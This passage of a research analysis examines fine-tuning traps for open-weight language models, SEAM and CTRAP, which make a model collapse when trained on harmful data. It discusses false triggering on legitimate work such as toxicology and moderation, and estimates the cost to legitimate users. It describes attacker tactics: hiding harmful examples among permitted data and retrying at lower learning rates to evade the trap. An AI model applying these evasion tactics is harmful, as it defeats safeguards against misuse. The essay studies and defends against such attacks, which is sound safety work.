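
### SEAM on sensitive but harmless prompts

The test closest to the boundary used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound sensitive. Wang, Zhu and Wang had GPT-5-mini answer 2,000 of them, fine-tuned the models on the answers for three passes, and then counted how often each model refused safe and unsafe prompts from another collection, XSTest.

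| | Safe prompts refused, before → after | Unsafe prompts refused, before → after | Zero-shot score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 0.24 → 0.14 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 51.6% → 52.6% |
| SEAM | 0.16 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 50.8% → 52.4% |

SEAM wrongly refused fewer prompts than the unprotected model, both before and after fine-tuning, and lost none of its general ability.

But Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned these models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, the setting in the paper's LoRA attacks, these contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

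The same paper classes LoRA as a weak form of attack. After two LoRA attacks with harmful data, SEAM's zero-shot scores were 48.6% and 47.7%. When the attacks added LoRA weights to more parts of the network, the scores were 45.3% and 43.6%, still far above the roughly 25% of a collapsed model. A SEAM model could therefore have responded to OR-Bench exactly as it does to harmful data and still have worked after the test.

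The test provides a little evidence against false triggering. The zero-shot score rose by 1.6 points with OR-Bench but fell by 2 to 7 points in the harmful LoRA attacks. If the runs were similarly strong, the trap didn't react to OR-Bench as strongly as it does to harmful data. It could still have reacted weakly, and a stronger run might turn that reaction into serious damage.

A fair test would use training settings at which harmful data destroy the protected model. For SEAM, full fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 is enough. It lowered the protected model's zero-shot score from about 50.8% to 25.8%, while the unprotected model's score fell only from 51.6% to 49.8%. SEAM's protection therefore accounted for about $25.0-1.8=23.2$ percentage points of the drop.

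Suppose the defender now trains both models on toxicology data with the same settings. If the protected model falls to 40.8% and the unprotected one to 50.6%, the trap accounts for $10.0-1.0=9.0$ points of the protected model's drop, or 39% of the damage that harmful data cause. The defender should also check whether the model learned the toxicology task, since that is what the user wanted.

### CTRAP's harmless runs

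Yi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in this respect. They also used LoRA, but with the same learning rate and 20 passes for both harmful and harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning could set off the trap at these settings, and the paper includes answers that break down into repetitions of "error". Averaged over three models, accuracy after harmless fine-tuning barely differed from that of models with ordinary safety training: 93.7% versus 93.0% on SST2, 84.9% versus 85.6% on AGNEWS, and 40.7% for both on GSM8K.

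The averages hide some differences between models. On GSM8K, CTRAP lowered Qwen 2's score from 60.5% to 57.5% and raised Gemma 2's from 50.7% to 53.8%. The Llama 2 results are less informative than the others because the trap only partly worked on that model. After Llama 2 was trained on 500 harmful examples, a classifier still flagged 30.7% of its answers, compared with 52.6% without CTRAP. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt CTRAP on another model, Zephyr. They found that harmful training lowered general ability from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. If such a model still worked after harmless training, that would be weak evidence that the trap avoids false triggering, because the model also works after harmful training.

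All three tasks are far from the blocked topics, and they can't show whether the trap is too strong. When Yi and colleagues varied the weight on the collapse term from 0.01 to 1, SST2 accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 92.9% and was highest at the two largest weights.

They also plotted the harmful loss and the collapse loss during fine-tuning. The collapse loss rose sharply on harmful data, rose more slowly on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and stayed nearly flat on purely harmless data. They interpret a rise as collapse. But by their formula, the loss is low when the model repeats "error", so a rise should indicate less collapse. The curves may show some other quantity. A flat curve is reassuring under either interpretation, but a defender can't use the curves to determine how much ability a partly triggered model has lost.

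Harmless data mixed with some harmful examples is the worrying case for the company with insults in its chat logs, since Yi and colleagues say it activates the trap. They tested SST2 data with 5% to 25% harmful examples and report that a classifier flagged only 1.3% to 3.3% of Gemma 2's answers. They don't report how well those models could still classify film reviews, which a legitimate user would need to know.

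### Building a test set near the boundary

A better test set would contain legitimate work that shares as much as possible with the proxy. Four fields cover different kinds of overlap:

| Field | Legitimate fine-tuning data | What they share with harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | Poison centre notes on doses, symptoms and antidotes | Topic and technical facts |
| Security defence | Analyses of malware and reports on software flaws | Topic, and sometimes working code |
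| Content moderation | Abusive posts, each labelled with the rule it breaks | The harmful text itself |
| Crime fiction | Scenes in which characters threaten, deceive or kill | Wording and described acts |

The examples of permitted use should be real working data where possible. A chat model might add warnings and leave out doses, which would make its examples easier to tell apart from the proxy than a poison centre's real notes are.

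Whether fine-tuning for content moderation sets off the trap might also depend on how the program computes the loss. Many programs compute it only on the answer, which here is a short label such as "harassment". Others compute it on the whole text, so the model also learns to write the abusive post. The defender should test the same dataset with both kinds of program.

The defender can use two matched datasets to test whether topic or wording triggers the block. One covers a dangerous topic in neutral language, such as the treatment of pesticide poisoning. The other covers a safe topic in alarming language, such as killing weeds or a program that crashes and burns. If only the first dataset damages the model, the topic is the trigger. If only the second does, the wording is the trigger, and more varied proxy data might help.

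Each permitted-use dataset should be as large as the harmful one and be tested with the same training settings, including high learning rates. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared toolkit for testing open-weight models against tampering, already covers both harmless and hostile fine-tuning and measures general ability and safety. A defender could add datasets like these to it.

### Adding nearby data to the permitted side

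If the test finds false triggering, the obvious remedy is to add some of the nearby data to the permitted domain. For an image classifier, the defender can simply add photographs from the new camera with their correct labels.

Avoiding false triggering is less simple for a model that collapses during fine-tuning. If the defender added toxicology to SEAM's ordinary data, training would make the gradient on harmful data oppose the gradient on a mixture of toxicology and general instructions. But a toxicologist's fine-tuning is safe only if the toxicology gradient aligns with the gradient on general tasks, and SEAM's objective doesn't require that.

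It would be more direct to rehearse the legitimate fine-tuning. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and rewards collapse afterwards. A defender could add a matching term for a legitimate step:

$$\mu\,\ell\big(\theta-s\,\nabla\ell(\theta;D_{\text{near}});\,D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{near}}$ is the toxicology data, $s$ is the step size, and $\mu$ is the term's weight. The loss is low if the model can still hold an ordinary conversation after learning some toxicology. Like CTRAP's own term, this one accounts for only one training step, so the defender would still have to test the model after longer training.

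Either remedy can weaken the block. If a model must still work after training on lethal doses and their effects, an attacker can train it on those facts and then ask for a poisoning plan. An attacker can also hide harmful examples among permitted ones. SEAM narrowly withstood this attack when the permitted examples were general instructions from Alpaca, but questions about poisons would probably be better hidden among toxicology examples.

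After adding each permitted field to training, the defender should repeat the attacks, including some that mix harmful data with the newly permitted kind. Leaving one nearby field out of training also helps. If the defender adds toxicology and content moderation and the model then tolerates crime fiction too, other legitimate uses that nobody thought of may also be safe from false triggering.

Some permitted uses will still overlap with misuse. A security company and a criminal may train a model on the same exploit code, and the code doesn't identify who is using it. The defender then has to choose between blocking some legitimate work and allowing some misuse, and the choice may depend on the harm. They might accept damage to some legitimate work to block biological weapons but not to block rude jokes.

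### How many legitimate users a block would damage

Even a low rate of false triggering can affect many people, because nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model has a legitimate purpose. Suppose 10,000 people fine-tune a published model and ten of them are malicious. If the block wrongly damages 2% of legitimate models, it damages

$$9{,}990\times0.02\approx200$$

If the block also stops all ten attackers, it damages 210 models, about 95% of which belong to legitimate users. The block would need a false-trigger rate of about 0.1% to damage no more legitimate models than malicious ones.

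The trap will also probably stop fewer than ten attackers, since an attacker who suspects a trap can download the file again and try a lower learning rate. Legitimate users who don't know about the trap may give up.

A block that damages 200 legitimate models for every ten attackers it stops is worthwhile if stopping one attacker prevents more than 20 times the loss from damaging one legitimate model. That is easy to believe if the attacker is building a biological weapon, but much harder if they are writing fake product reviews.

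The average rate also hides that false triggers may be concentrated in a few groups of users. Suppose 500 of the 9,990 legitimate users work in fields near the boundary and all the false triggers occur among them. The overall rate is still 2%, but 40% of those 500 people lose their models. Tests on film reviews and school mathematics would show no false triggering.

A few successful tests can't establish a low rate of false triggering. Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned SEAM on eight harmless datasets other than Alpaca without a collapse. Even if those were a random sample of legitimate uses, the true rate could be as high as 31%, by the calculation used earlier for held-out harm categories. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take 149 datasets without a failure, and showing it is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000.

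### Who bears the cost, and whether they can find the cause

When the block triggers on a permitted use, people other than the developer who chose it lose their work. People whose jobs bring them close to the harm, such as poison specialists, moderators and security analysts, are most at risk, and some of them work to prevent the same misuse the block is meant to stop. A large company can afford to repeat a failed training run with another model, while a small charity may have spent its whole computing budget on the first attempt.

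The user can start again from the original file, which is still intact, but probably can't save the damaged copy, since Wang, Zhu and Wang couldn't repair a collapsed SEAM model. The damage may also extend well beyond the sensitive subject. In their experiments, harmful fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 lowered the general zero-shot score to 26.3%, even when SEAM's ordinary data consisted only of mathematics problems.

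A user who sees a model deteriorate has no particular reason to suspect a hidden block. Complete collapse is easy to see, but its cause is hard to identify. A SEAM model that writes strings of commas looks like the result of a learning rate set too high, and a CTRAP model that repeats "error" looks like a software fault. Partial damage is harder to recognise, because ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model worse in unexpected ways. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning on empathetic conversations, revealed personal details that the original model had correctly withheld.

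A user who suspects a false trigger can check by changing one thing at a time. They can fine-tune the protected model on unrelated harmless data with the same settings, then fine-tune a similar unprotected model on their own data. If both runs succeed, a false trigger probably caused the original failure. They can then remove parts of the dataset to find which examples are responsible. This takes several training runs and some expertise, and the user has to know that such blocks exist.

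A fine-tuning service runs the training itself, so it can stop when the model's ordinary abilities start to decline. Nobody monitors the training when a person fine-tunes a downloaded model, so the developer should state in the documentation that the model contains a block, which subjects the proxy covered, what a collapse looks like, and which nearby uses and training settings passed the tests. Attackers will read this too, but they can discover most of it by experiment. A toxicologist who reads it can choose another model before spending any money.
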